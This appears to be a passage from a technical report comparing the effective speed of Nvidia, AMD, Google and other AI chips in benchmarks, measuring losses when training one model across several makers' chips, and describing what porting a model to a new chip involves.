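Very large clusters waste more of their capacity in this test, so only clusters of similar size make a fair comparison. Per H100e, 2,048 TPUs deliver 0.87 times as much work as 1,024 GB300s, and 8,192 TPUs deliver 1.10 times as much as 10,240 GB300s. The larger cluster is at a slight disadvantage in each case, so the two chips are probably about equal per H100e in this kind of training.

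The GB200 and GB300 are rated at the same 8-bit speed, but the GB200s did two-thirds as much work as the GB300s. Some of the difference may come from differences between the companies that ran them, and some from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The gap between these two Nvidia chips is larger than the gap between Nvidia's chips and Google's.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 3.5 times the rating of a GB300. But Rubin was only about twice as fast in one of Nvidia's seven benchmark comparisons, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast in the other six. Rubin's software is new, and Nvidia says reruns with a later version were faster on three tests, though MLCommons hasn't verified those results.

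The v6.1 round also included a reinforcement learning test, in which Qwen3.5-397B writes code and learns from how well the code works. The chips spend much of this test generating text, so it provides rare public evidence of how TPUs perform at inference. Google's 640 TPUs took 18.02 minutes, or about 11,500 chip-minutes. CoreWeave's 256 GB200 GPUs took 22.78 minutes, or about 5,800 chip-minutes. Per H100e, the TPUs delivered a little over half as much as the GB200s. Cluster size may explain a lot of this difference. Nvidia's 1,024 Rubin GPUs used 10,700 chip-minutes, far more than the GB200s, even though each Rubin GPU is faster.

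Chips with the same rated speed can also deliver different speeds because they draw different amounts of power. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), the British benchmarking company KRAI, one of the entrants, describes adapting Nvidia's v5.0 code to fine-tune Llama 2 70B on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips have the same 8-bit rating as the H200 but took 30–35% longer than an equal number of H200s, so their e relative to the H200 is about 0.75. Each GH200 drew 510 watts, compared with 700 for each H200, and KRAI attributes most of the slowdown to the lower power.

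The training evidence for AMD's chips comes mainly from AMD itself. It reports that the MI355X fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast in v6.0 as the MI300X had in v5.0. The newer chip's rated 8-bit speed is only 1.9 times as high, so the rest of the gain must come from elsewhere, mainly from software and the new FP4 training recipe described in AMD (2026). AMD calls the MI355X "competitive" with Nvidia's B200 on two language models but doesn't give a ratio in its statement.

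### Inference results

In the inference tests, entrants run trained models and report how many tokens per second their systems produce at a required accuracy. For the April 2026 round, v6.0, Nvidia reports 2.49 million tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, where no user is waiting. This record entry, which Nvidia's own engineers tuned, used 288 GB300 GPUs, so each GPU produced about 8,660 tokens a second. Like DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 74 billion operations. Each GPU therefore performed around 640 trillion useful operations a second, about 13% of its 8-bit rating. This estimate excludes the work of processing prompts and attending to earlier text.

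By September 2026, whether AMD or Nvidia led depended on the model. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that 512 AMD MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server tests. Nvidia's largest GB200 and GB300 entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's win doesn't establish that its individual chips were faster. The GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems, while AMD's platform beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B.

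The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open alternative to MLPerf, launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and later renamed InferenceX. It continually tests common open-source software on many chips instead of waiting for companies to submit results. The first tests covered seven Nvidia and AMD systems, from the H100 and MI300X to the GB200 NVL72. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chips were ahead of Nvidia's chips of the same generation on some models and speeds and behind on others. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) added the GB300 NVL72 and setups that run prefill and decode on separate servers.

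InferenceX measures total output at different response speeds, and output falls steeply as responses get faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A search for software flaws that has weeks to finish doesn't need fast replies, so it could run at low speeds, where each GPU produces more. A ratio between two chips' output measured at high speeds may not hold at these low speeds.

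At the fast end, chips fall well short even of the memory limit. SemiAnalysis calculates that GLM-5, a large open model, requires reading 42 gigabytes of weights per token in an 8-bit format. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 1,500 tokens a second for a single user. In an August 2026 test with prompts of 8,000 tokens, the fastest conventional software at 8 bits reached 114 tokens a second on B300s. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode phase into one continuously running kernel, reached 340 on B200s. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to delays in starting and synchronising thousands of small kernels.

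AMD's MI355X took 18.2 seconds to finish the decode phase of the same test, while the best conventional result was 6.5 seconds, using Nvidia's 4-bit format. The two makers' chips have about the same rated speed and bandwidth, so the number format and the software probably account for most of the gap. The test again measures quick replies, so it's a poor guide to what an MI355X could deliver in large batches.

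### Software updates on unchanged chips

Software can change a benchmark score as much as a new generation of chips. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the GB300 NVL72's inference throughput by up to 2.7 times between v5.1 and v6.0, about seven months apart. HardverFokusz.hu reports a further improvement of up to 1.6 times by v6.1. Each figure is the largest gain on any test, and the two may come from different models, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total.

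The gains seem smaller in training. In June 2026, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300s in 2.02 minutes, or 16,500 chip-minutes. Five months later, Nvidia's run on 10,240 GB300s took 14,100 chip-minutes, about 15% less, even though a larger cluster usually wastes more chip time.

Training time also depends on the training recipe. In MLPerf's open division, which allows more changes, the server maker HPE cut the time to train Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50 without faster chips, by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches.

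A coalition with a deadline therefore has to account for changes in e over time. A chip family with immature software may have a low e in the first week and a much higher one after a few months. Some gains also don't carry over to other models. TileRT supports only a handful of models, and its developers have to do substantial work for each new design.

### What the tests leave out

Chipmakers decide which tests to enter and how to tune for them. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different models, system sizes and scenarios, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls the results only partially comparable. SemiAnalysis objects that entrants to existing benchmarks often submit software built for the test, which doesn't reflect ordinary use. This criticism has some merit, although other companies can at least reproduce the results. NAND Research's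 *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own scores. But those partners presumably used much the same tuned software, and there might be no software tuned for a coalition's model.

TPU inference is a large gap in the benchmarks. Google entered the TPU v6e in the April 2025 MLPerf inference round but no TPU in the next two, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In October 2025, SemiAnalysis planned to add TPUs and Trainium to its own benchmark within two months, but in August 2026 it was still promising TPUv7 results "soon".

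None of the results above includes a Trainium or Ascend chip. The remaining evidence for these chips is the utilization that developers report for their own large training runs. Utilization is the share of rated speed that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. In 16-bit training, Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Google reported 46% in 2022 for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Huawei reported 30% in 2025 for Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

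The Ascend figure is roughly three-quarters of Meta's, but the models differ. Pangu Ultra MoE, like DeepSeek-V3, sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, which adds traffic between chips and tends to lower utilization on any hardware. No comparable public figure seems to exist for a large run on Trainium2.

### Ranges for e

The ranges below combine the specifications with the measurements. The results above don't compare the H100 directly with the newest chips, so the measured values for Blackwell, TPUv7 and MI355X assume that the GB300's speed relative to the H100 exactly matches the ratio of their 8-bit ratings. If the GB300 delivers 20% less than that, those values also fall by 20%.

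| Chips | e in prefill or training | e in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.5 in 16 bits, 1.0 in INT8 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.0 | 1.0–8.0, depending on batch size |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0.7–1.0; up to 3 on paper in FP4 | 0.9 on paper; 1.9 in FP4 |
| Google TPUv7 | 0.9–1.1 | no direct measurement; 0.9 on paper |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.5 in 16 bits, 1.0 in INT8 | no direct measurement; 0.5 on paper |
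| AMD MI355X | no defensible range | 0.4–0.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | no defensible range | no defensible range; 1.3 on paper |
| Huawei Ascend | no defensible range | no defensible range; 1.2 on paper |

The 0.4 for the MI355X comes from the test of quick replies and is probably too pessimistic for a search that can use large batches. The paper values are upper limits on bandwidth, and the GLM-5 results suggest that real software can achieve far less.

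The decode column may matter more for a search by AI agents, which repeatedly return to the same long context. SemiAnalysis built its AgentX test from recorded sessions of coding agents. The median input is 140,000 tokens, but in theory the chip could reuse about 99% of a typical input from earlier steps and process only about a thousand new tokens. If flaw searches look similar, and the chips have enough memory to keep those contexts, prefill takes less time and decode takes up most of the total. Public measurements of TPUs and Trainium are weakest for decode.

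## Experiments: training one model on several makers' chips

When several chip families train one model together, they lose time exchanging data and waiting for one another. The factor k, which accounts for those losses, is the speed of the joint run divided by the sum of the families' speeds in separate runs.

Suppose a coalition joins 1,000 chips of speed 1 to 1,000 chips of speed 0.5. If the work is split equally, the fast chips wait for the slow ones, and all 2,000 do only as much work as the 1,000 fast chips would alone, so k is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. If each fast chip instead gets twice as much work as each slow one, all the chips finish at the same time and do the work of 1,500 fast chips, minus communication losses.

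An equal split can also make the cluster slower than the fast chips would be alone. If the slow chips run at 0.4 times the speed of the fast ones, the whole cluster does the work of only 800 fast chips, and the coalition would do better to leave the slow ones out. The same problem arises within one chip family. A B200 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so a run that gave equal work to equal numbers of both would have a k of about 0.57, even though the two chips share their software.

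### Dividing the work by speed

Engineers have to measure each chip's training speed before dividing the work by speed, because rated speeds can be badly wrong for this purpose. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an Nvidia V100 trained models about twice as fast as an AMD Radeon Pro W7800, although their 16-bit ratings are 112 and 90.5 trillion operations a second. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to AMD's less mature software. A split by rated speed would have given the V100s 55% of the work instead of 67%. The V100s would then have sat idle at each step until the AMD GPUs finished, and the cluster would have lost about a quarter of its potential speed.

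A chip's rating can also understate its relative speed. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a 24-layer Llama model on 16 chips of each of three kinds. The H20 reached 65% of the A100's speed, although its 16-bit rating is less than half as high. Measuring speed takes little time. Kim and colleagues' trial run took 80 seconds for their largest model, and Qi and colleagues needed 8 to 20 minutes per cluster.

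Engineers then apply the measured speeds differently for each kind of parallelism. In data parallelism, they give faster chips more text. With a batch of 3,000 sequences, each of the 1,000 fast chips in the example could take two and each slow chip one. When the chips combine their gradients, the software has to weight each chip's average by the number of sequences it processed, or each sequence on a slow chip would count twice as much as one on a fast chip.

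Memory limits this method because giving a chip less text doesn't reduce the memory the model needs. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.6 terabytes. Holding it takes 17 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, or 50 chips with 32 gigabytes each, before they process any text. Tang and colleagues add that very large models often leave room for only one sequence at a time, which makes it hard to adjust the shares.

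In pipeline parallelism, faster chips get more layers. A 96-layer model could have 64 layers on the fast chips and 32 on the slow ones. The software splits the batch into micro-batches, which pass through the stages one after another. The early stages have to keep intermediate results for many micro-batches until the backward pass reaches them, so they need more memory than the late stages.

Tang and colleagues therefore place the chips with the most memory first. In their example, 16 chips of one kind hold the first 14 layers of an 18-layer model, split into stages of eight and six layers. Four chips of another kind hold the last four layers. If a stage runs short of memory, its chips can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which takes extra arithmetic.

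Tensor parallelism could in principle split each matrix unequally, with twice as many columns on the fast chips. The trouble is the traffic. Tang and colleagues' 100-billion-parameter model has 96 layers, and what one layer passes to the next for a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes up about 67 megabytes in 16 bits. If one copy of the model handles 128 sequences per step, the link between two makers' chips has to carry roughly:

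- 17 gigabytes for pipeline parallelism, counting both directions;
- 200 gigabytes for data parallelism, for one set of gradients;
- 1,650 gigabytes for tensor parallelism, in the forward pass alone.

A training step of this model takes about a minute on 256 of Tang and colleagues' chips, so the chips can easily send 17 gigabytes while they compute. Most designs therefore switch from one maker's chips to another's at a pipeline boundary and keep tensor parallelism inside a single server.

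Finding a good plan is a large search problem. Qi and colleagues calculate that an 80-layer model on three clusters with 1,024 chips in total has more than 10^110 possible plans. Software can discard nearly all of them with simple rules, such as using the same settings for all chips of one kind. Tang and colleagues' program took 12 seconds to plan a run on 1,408 chips, so planning probably wouldn't delay a coalition much once the model runs on each kind of chip.

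### Connecting two communication libraries

Nvidia's NCCL and AMD's RCCL are similar because AMD develops RCCL from NCCL's code, but neither library can include the other maker's GPUs in its communication group. Both libraries run kernels on the GPUs, and neither maker's GPUs can run the other's kernels. Earlier systems for mixed training, such as Metis and Whale, avoided this problem by combining only different generations of Nvidia GPUs.

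*HetCCL: Enabling Collective Communication For Mixed-Vendor Heterogeneous Clusters* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways around it. The data can go through the memory of the host (the server that holds the accelerators) or directly between the chips by RDMA. This HetCCL is a separate project from Kim and colleagues' library of the same name.

| Step | Copying through the host | Direct transfer |
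|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sending chip copies its data into host memory | The sending chip copies its data into a buffer in its own memory that the network card can read |
| 2 | The host's processor sends the data over the network | The host's processor tells the network card which buffer to send |
| 3 | The receiving host stores the data in its memory | The network cards move the data straight into the other chip's memory |
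| 4 | The receiving host copies the data to its chip | The receiving chip copies the data to where the job needs it |

Direct transfer still involves two copies, but both stay within the chips' fast memory. When Wang and colleagues moved two gigabytes, the copies to and from host memory took more than 3.8 times as long as the copies within the chips. Their library also cuts large transfers into four-megabyte pieces, so one piece can cross the network while the chip copies the next. In tests between two makers' chips, the library reached more than six times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common library that copies through the host.

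Direct transfer speeds up training much less than these tests suggest, because chips spend most of each step computing. Wang and colleagues found that it shortened training steps by 9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 17% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with Gloo. Tang and colleagues found a similar difference on 1,408 chips, where copying through the host made each step 10% longer. Giving every stage the same number of layers made each step 26% longer. A coalition with little time should therefore first work out how many layers to give each stage, and could use the slower transfers for a while.

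Sending traffic through the hosts is slower but easier to build, and Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) started with this approach in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*. They changed the training framework Megatron so that only the traffic between pipeline stages went through the hosts, while NCCL and RCCL handled all communication within each maker's group. Their later direct version was faster, but training often hung during development and needed a lot of debugging. They warn that similar interfaces don't save engineers much of this work.

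Adding numbers from different makers' chips is harder than moving them between the chips. To combine gradients, a chip has to run a kernel that adds them, and a small maker may not offer the tools to write one. Wang and colleagues avoid writing new kernels. Their software places the incoming data on a second chip in the receiving group, then calls the maker's own library to add the data on the two chips.

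This works with any maker's library but is slower. The mixed clusters reached 86–98% of the bandwidth of the slower maker's own library when collecting data from all chips, but at most 71% when adding data up. Data parallelism across makers needs this addition at every training step, which is another reason to split the model between makers at a pipeline boundary instead.

### Mixed runs on 16 to 64 chips

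Kim and colleagues' experiment fits the definition of k most closely. They measured the training speed of eight V100s and of eight W7800s, added the two, and compared the total with the speed of a joint run on all 16 GPUs. The models had between 125 million and 3 billion parameters. The joint run reached about 90% of the total on average and 97% at best. The joint run was up to 1.48 times as fast as the V100s alone.

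These GPUs lacked fast links like NVLink, which probably made the ratio higher than it would be with them. The GPUs already spent much of their time waiting for the network in the separate runs, so mixing them could not slow them much more. Dividing the text 2:1 instead of equally should in theory have made the joint run 1.5 times as fast, but the gain was 1.22 times for the smallest model and only 1.08 times for the largest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to communication. With a k of about 0.9 for the largest model, an equal split would therefore still have reached roughly 0.83, far above the 0.67 in the example.

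Hu and colleagues trained models across two servers with modern GPUs and fast links, one with eight Nvidia H200s and the other with eight AMD MI325Xs. The joint run reached 98.2% of the H200 server's throughput on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 94.4% on Qwen2-7B. Its throughput was 0.9% and 2.3% higher than the AMD server's, respectively.

Hu and colleagues almost certainly mean these percentages as throughput per GPU, which would put k between 0.98 and 1.00. They chose the split to maximise throughput per GPU, and they expected the joint run to fall between the two makers' separate runs, as an average would. If the percentages were totals, 16 GPUs would have done slightly less work than eight, and k would be about 0.49.

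The comparison is fair in one respect, since each separate run stayed within a single server and avoided the slower network. But it hardly tests an unequal split, because the two GPUs trained at nearly the same speed and the best division of the Llama model was 17 layers on Nvidia and 15 on AMD. Even so, Hu and colleagues warn that a bad division can make the joint run slower than the slowest single server.

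Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia A800s and unnamed chips from another maker. With 16 chips of each kind, the joint run was 56% faster than the A800s alone and 64% faster than the other chips alone. If the A800s' speed is 1, the other chips' speed is 0.95 and the joint run's is 1.56, so k, which they don't calculate, is 1.56/1.95, or 0.80.

Results for the other cluster sizes suggest that k falls quickly as the cluster grows. The same calculation gives about 0.95 with eight chips of each kind, and at most 0.60 with 32 of each when compared with four separate runs on 16 chips.

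However, Wang and colleagues used the same batch of 512 sequences in all these runs. Each chip therefore processed 32 sequences per step in the separate runs but only eight in the largest joint run, which left less computation to overlap with communication. A cluster of 64 A800s would have slowed down too. Without a result for such a cluster, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from mixing makers.

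The evidence that mixed training produces an equally good model is limited. Kim and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on each maker's GPUs alone and on the mixture, and the final losses differed by less than 0.7%. Hu and colleagues' loss curves nearly coincide over 500 steps. Both results rule out large errors in the exchange of data, but small numerical differences might take far longer to show. Wang and colleagues report no such check.

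### Runs on hundreds or thousands of chips

Among these experiments, only the one by Tang and colleagues provides values of k at large scale. They trained their 100-billion-parameter model on four kinds of chip from unnamed makers. They first trained it separately on 256 chips of each kind, using batches of two million tokens.

| Chip | 16-bit speed relative to A100 | Memory (GB) | How the chip coped with limited memory | Tokens per second per chip |
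|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1.0 | 96 | No special measures | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5–1.0 | 64 | Recalculated intermediate results | 143.7 |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 | Recalculated intermediate results | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2.0 | 32 | Moved data to host memory | 99.5 |

They then trained the model jointly on 768 chips (A, B and C) and on all 1,024. The larger batches in the last column are the sums of the separate batches.

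| Joint run | k with a batch of 2 million tokens | k with a larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips (A, B and C) | 0.90 | 1.09 (6 million tokens) |
| 1,024 chips (A, B, C and D) | 0.77 | 1.04 (8 million tokens) |

k can exceed one because chips with little memory work inefficiently on their own. Chip D has the highest rated speed, but so little memory that in the separate runs it did less than half as much work per rated operation as chip A. In a joint pipeline, chips with plenty of memory can take the early stages and leave the late stages, which need less memory, to the others. Tang and colleagues describe this effect for chips A and B. Alone, B has to recalculate intermediate results or split its matrices among more chips. When A takes the early stages, B no longer has to do either and can spend its time on useful arithmetic.

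That is a real benefit of mixing, and a coalition with similarly unbalanced chips could get it too. But it also means that the joint runs were compared against weak baselines. Mixing would help less with H200s or MI325Xs, which have much more memory.

Batch size accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. A pipeline is partly idle while the first micro-batches fill it and the last ones drain out. With p equally fast stages and m micro-batches, the idle share of each step is:

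(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Chip A's separate run had 16 stages and about 128 micro-batches, so it was idle for 10% of the time. A joint run on three times as many chips, with 48 stages and the same 128 micro-batches, would be idle for 27% of the time. Tripling the batch would reduce that to 11%. Being idle for 27% of the time instead of 11% would slow training by about 18%, which almost exactly matches the measured drop from 1.09 to 0.90, although the real number of stages may have been different.

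Which column is fairer depends on the training recipe. At two million tokens, the joint run takes the same learning steps as each separate run but divides the same amount of work among three or four times as many chips. A cluster of identical chips would lose speed in the same way, so the loss in the left column comes partly from the number of chips, not just from mixing them. With the larger batch, each chip has about as much work as in the separate runs. But a model usually learns less per token once batches grow beyond a certain size, and tokens per second doesn't measure that. A run on 768 or 1,024 identical chips would have settled the question, but Tang and colleagues didn't include one.

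The left column also shows that an extra chip family can add much less speed than it reaches on its own. The 256 D chips processed about 25,500 tokens a second by themselves. With the batch held at two million tokens, adding them to the other 768 chips raised the joint speed from about 74,900 to 84,500 tokens a second, a gain of only 38% of the D chips' separate speed. With the larger batches, the gain was 89%.

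Tang and colleagues also combined chips A and B in clusters of up to 2,432 chips. In the best result from all their experiments, the mixed cluster's speed was 16% above the sum of the speeds its groups of chips reached separately. They compared the training loss on each kind of chip with the loss on an A100, but they report no such comparison for a mixed run. The evidence that the resulting model is sound is therefore weakest for the largest joint runs.

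All of these clusters had fast networks. But a coalition's chips would be in many places, and combining different makers' chips would often mean combining sites, since Google keeps its TPUs in its own data centres. Qi and colleagues used up to 736 devices in four clusters, connected by links much slower than those inside each cluster. In one of their tests, a training step took 9.5 seconds within one cluster, 14.9 seconds across two and 29.7 seconds across four.

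They recovered much of this loss by treating the transfer between clusters as a separate pipeline stage, so that chips work on other micro-batches in the meantime. This made steps 1.68 to 1.84 times as fast as a standard schedule did. The data went through host memory, where the extra copies matter less because the network between sites is so slow. HetAuto's headline result, up to 1.57 times the throughput of other methods, compares ways of planning a mixed run. It isn't a value of k because it doesn't include the summed speed of separate runs.

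Qi and colleagues argue that an organisation often can't do a training run without mixing chips, because it can't get enough identical ones in one place. For such an organisation, even a k of 0.6 would be worth having.

### Exchanging weights less often

Clusters can also avoid exchanging data at every step. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has trained a 100-billion-parameter model across as many as nine clusters with more than 10,000 chips. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. It then sends the total change in its weights to a central server, which merges the change into a shared model and sends back the result for the cluster to continue training.

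The clusters in this run used chips with rated 16-bit speeds from about 220 to 512 trillion operations a second. Together, the clusters had the nominal compute of about 3,300 H100s. Fast clusters don't have to wait for slow ones, because each reports to the server when it is ready. Li and colleagues put the overhead at less than 6% of each cluster's training time.

For a 100-billion-parameter model, each exchange involves about 400 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Exchanging after every step would make training impractically slow, but it adds little time if the clusters do it only once in many steps.

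The 6% covers only lost time, so k would be below 0.94 if the model also learns less from each token. This could happen because a slower cluster sends changes calculated from an old version of the shared model, and such changes may help less or even do damage. Li and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters of different speeds. A simple version of the method failed to converge, and the failure got worse as the differences in speed grew. Their own version compares each change with the history of earlier ones and reduces the influence of abnormal ones. In the test, its loss stayed close to that of ordinary training.

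The method also limits the effect of failures, a benefit that k doesn't capture. Li and colleagues counted 41 failures in 33 days of training, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. The looser arrangement meant that the other clusters could keep training after a failure in one, whereas in a coupled job each failure would probably have stopped all 10,000 chips, on average more than once a day.

This may be the most practical way for a coalition with several chip families to train a model together. Each family can use its own communication library and way of dividing the model, and only the format of the exchanged weights has to be the same across families. Engineers would still have to port the model's training code to every family, and each cluster would need enough memory for the whole model.

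### What k has to be

Adding another chip family to a coupled job helps only if k exceeds the existing chips' share of the combined compute. In the example with 1,000 fast and 1,000 slow chips, k must exceed 0.67.

The minimum k is much higher for a coalition that starts with Nvidia's chips, which make up 66% of the world's nominal compute, while AMD's make up 6%. If both delivered the same speed per H100e, adding all of AMD's chips to a run on all of Nvidia's would help only if k were above 66/72, or 0.92. Kim and colleagues' average of 0.90 falls just short. Mixing might lose less speed when one group is so much smaller, but none of the experiments with a known k used a mixture as uneven as eleven to one. Google's TPUs would add more compute than AMD's chips, so adding them would help at any k above 0.79.

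No value of k above comes from a run known to include TPUs or Trainium, which together make up about a quarter of nominal compute. Amazon has reportedly used both Trainium and Nvidia chips for its language model Nova Pro. This is weak evidence that a single run used both, because a developer can train a model on one kind of chip and fine-tune it on another, moving only a file of weights between them.

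Nothing in these experiments suggests that TPUs or Trainium can't be joined to GPUs. Direct transfer works only if the network card can read and write the chip's memory. Otherwise, data can be copied through the host, as long as the host can move data to and from the chip. This route is slower, but it might well be enough for a pipeline boundary, which carries very little traffic. Engineers would still have to make a compiler-driven stack like Google's work in step with PyTorch on GPUs, and it is hard to tell from the experiments between Nvidia and AMD how long that would take.

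The table collects the measured and implied values. The lower values for Tang and colleagues come from runs with an unchanged batch.

| Experiment | Chips in the joint run | Model size (parameters) | k | Loss check on the mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 8 V100, 8 W7800 | up to 3 billion | 0.90 on average, 0.97 at best | 1,000 steps |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 H200, 8 MI325X | 7–8 billion | 0.98–1.00, if throughput is per GPU | 500 steps |
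| Wang and colleagues | 8 A800, 8 from another maker | 8 billion | about 0.95 | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 A800, 16 from another maker | 8 billion | 0.80 | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 A800, 32 from another maker | 8 billion | at most 0.60 | None reported |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 of three kinds | 100 billion | 0.90–1.09 | None reported |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 of four kinds | 100 billion | 0.77–1.04 | None reported |

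A k between about 0.8 and 1.0 seems reasonable for a well-planned run on a fast network. The values above 1 depend on chips that had too little memory when used alone, and the 0.60 is probably due largely to a batch too small for 64 chips. A run spread over several sites would likely have a lower k unless the clusters exchanged weights less often.

This range applies only to clusters that are tiny compared with the world's stock. Tang and colleagues' 1,024 chips had the combined 16-bit speed of at most about 360 H100s, while the makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

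## Surveys and porting tests: moving a model to another chip

A search by independent copies avoids the losses that k measures, but its reach depends on a(t), the part of each chip family with a working, tested version of the model. Surveys of the chips developers use cover thousands of models but are poor evidence about a(t). Records of engineers moving one model to a new chip are much rarer but more useful.

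### What the surveys measure

*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examines the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for anyone to download. Software searched each model's description page, code and any attached paper for signs of the chips used in training, such as the word "CUDA" for Nvidia. A language model made the decision where the signs were weak. Of the 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia chips, and at least 40% showed no sign of any chip. Nvidia therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the models that showed a sign.

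The hardware a model was trained on is a weak guide to where it can run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips. But LMSYS (2026) lists DeepSeek's models among at least nine families that developers can run on TPUs with SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. A developer who mentions CUDA may also have just copied a standard installation guide.

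Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers name each kind of chip. Its total for 2026, projected from papers up to 1 June, is 49,339 mentions, of which 91% are of Nvidia chips. AMD has 472 and Huawei's Ascend 910 has 213.

These counts are weak evidence of which chips a coalition could borrow. The A100 accounts for 31% of mentions but under 2% of nominal compute, while Blackwell chips account for 2% of mentions and 37% of nominal compute. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in a year when Google was buying more TPUs than ever. Air Street Press itself warns that papers are a poor measure of what companies do privately.

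A more direct approach is to run the software and see what fails. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) ran over 60 functions from each of three frameworks on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, and the most popular functions did no better than the rest. The failure rate was 3% for JAX, a framework designed with TPUs in mind. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU.

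Those results explain why PyTorch developers used to avoid TPUs, but they are from PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022. Google and others have since rebuilt much of the software that runs PyTorch on TPUs.

### The steps of a port

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of what a port involves, because engineers documented their work on several chips from its release on 24 April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and a new kind of attention, the part of a model that uses earlier text.

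Engineers first need a serving program that knows the model's layers and runs on the chip. Shared tools have made this step much easier. vLLM, a widely used serving program, now runs PyTorch model definitions on TPUs without extra code changes. Google is building TorchTPU to let PyTorch use a TPU like any other device. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) say in *TorchTPU* that a developer should be able to change the device name to "tpu" without changing the core of a training script.

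Such a tool is slow to build, however. Google's conference slides, *TorchTPU* (2026), show that a team had a prototype in June and working distributed runs in November, and the models named in the slides have only one to two billion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September 2026.

The serving program also needs a kernel for every operation in the model. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each platform. It describes how a single missing operation can keep a whole model off a new chip, or force Meta to run that operation on separate servers. For choosing ads, the extra network trips are a problem because users are waiting. A flaw search could probably tolerate them if the missing operation were small.

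Triton, a language for writing kernels, helps with this step because the same code can compile for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own chips. But TorchTPU doesn't use Triton, so engineers have to write custom TPU kernels in other languages, such as Google's Pallas. Amazon's Trainium has its own language, NKI. A model with many hand-written Triton kernels is therefore much easier to move to AMD's chips than to Google's or Amazon's.

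**Number formats.** DeepSeek published V4 Pro with some weights in 4 bits and others in 8. Shan, Quilici and Chen could not run this version on AMD's MI355X on release day and had to use one entirely in 8 bits (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). The 8-bit version needs separate testing.

At 8 bits, V4 Pro's weights take up 1.6 terabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so it can hold the model only if most of the weights are in 4 bits. Otherwise the model has to run across two servers. Shan and colleagues found that a setup spanning many Nvidia GPUs worked almost immediately, but in June they still couldn't spread V4 Pro over several AMD servers.

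A model can also be hard to run on older chips from the same maker, even when the software stack is the same. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips struggle to serve Kimi K3, another large open model, at all. Hopper makes up 38% of Nvidia's compute, so more than a third of that compute could be unusable for such a model.

**Equivalence testing.** Ríos and colleagues cite an extreme case in which GLM-4.6's accuracy on a set of hard science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on which company served the model. They also cite research that found accuracy differences of up to 9%, due partly to the hardware. These smaller gaps are more worrying because they are harder to notice.

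V4 Pro had a fault of this kind on Nvidia's own chips. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, contained a kernel that could only handle vectors of 4,096 numbers, while V4 Pro uses vectors of 7,168. At first the program stopped with an error message, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced it without extending the kernel. For more than a week, anyone using the default settings got corrupted output without a crash. Shan and colleagues found the cause and wrote the fix.

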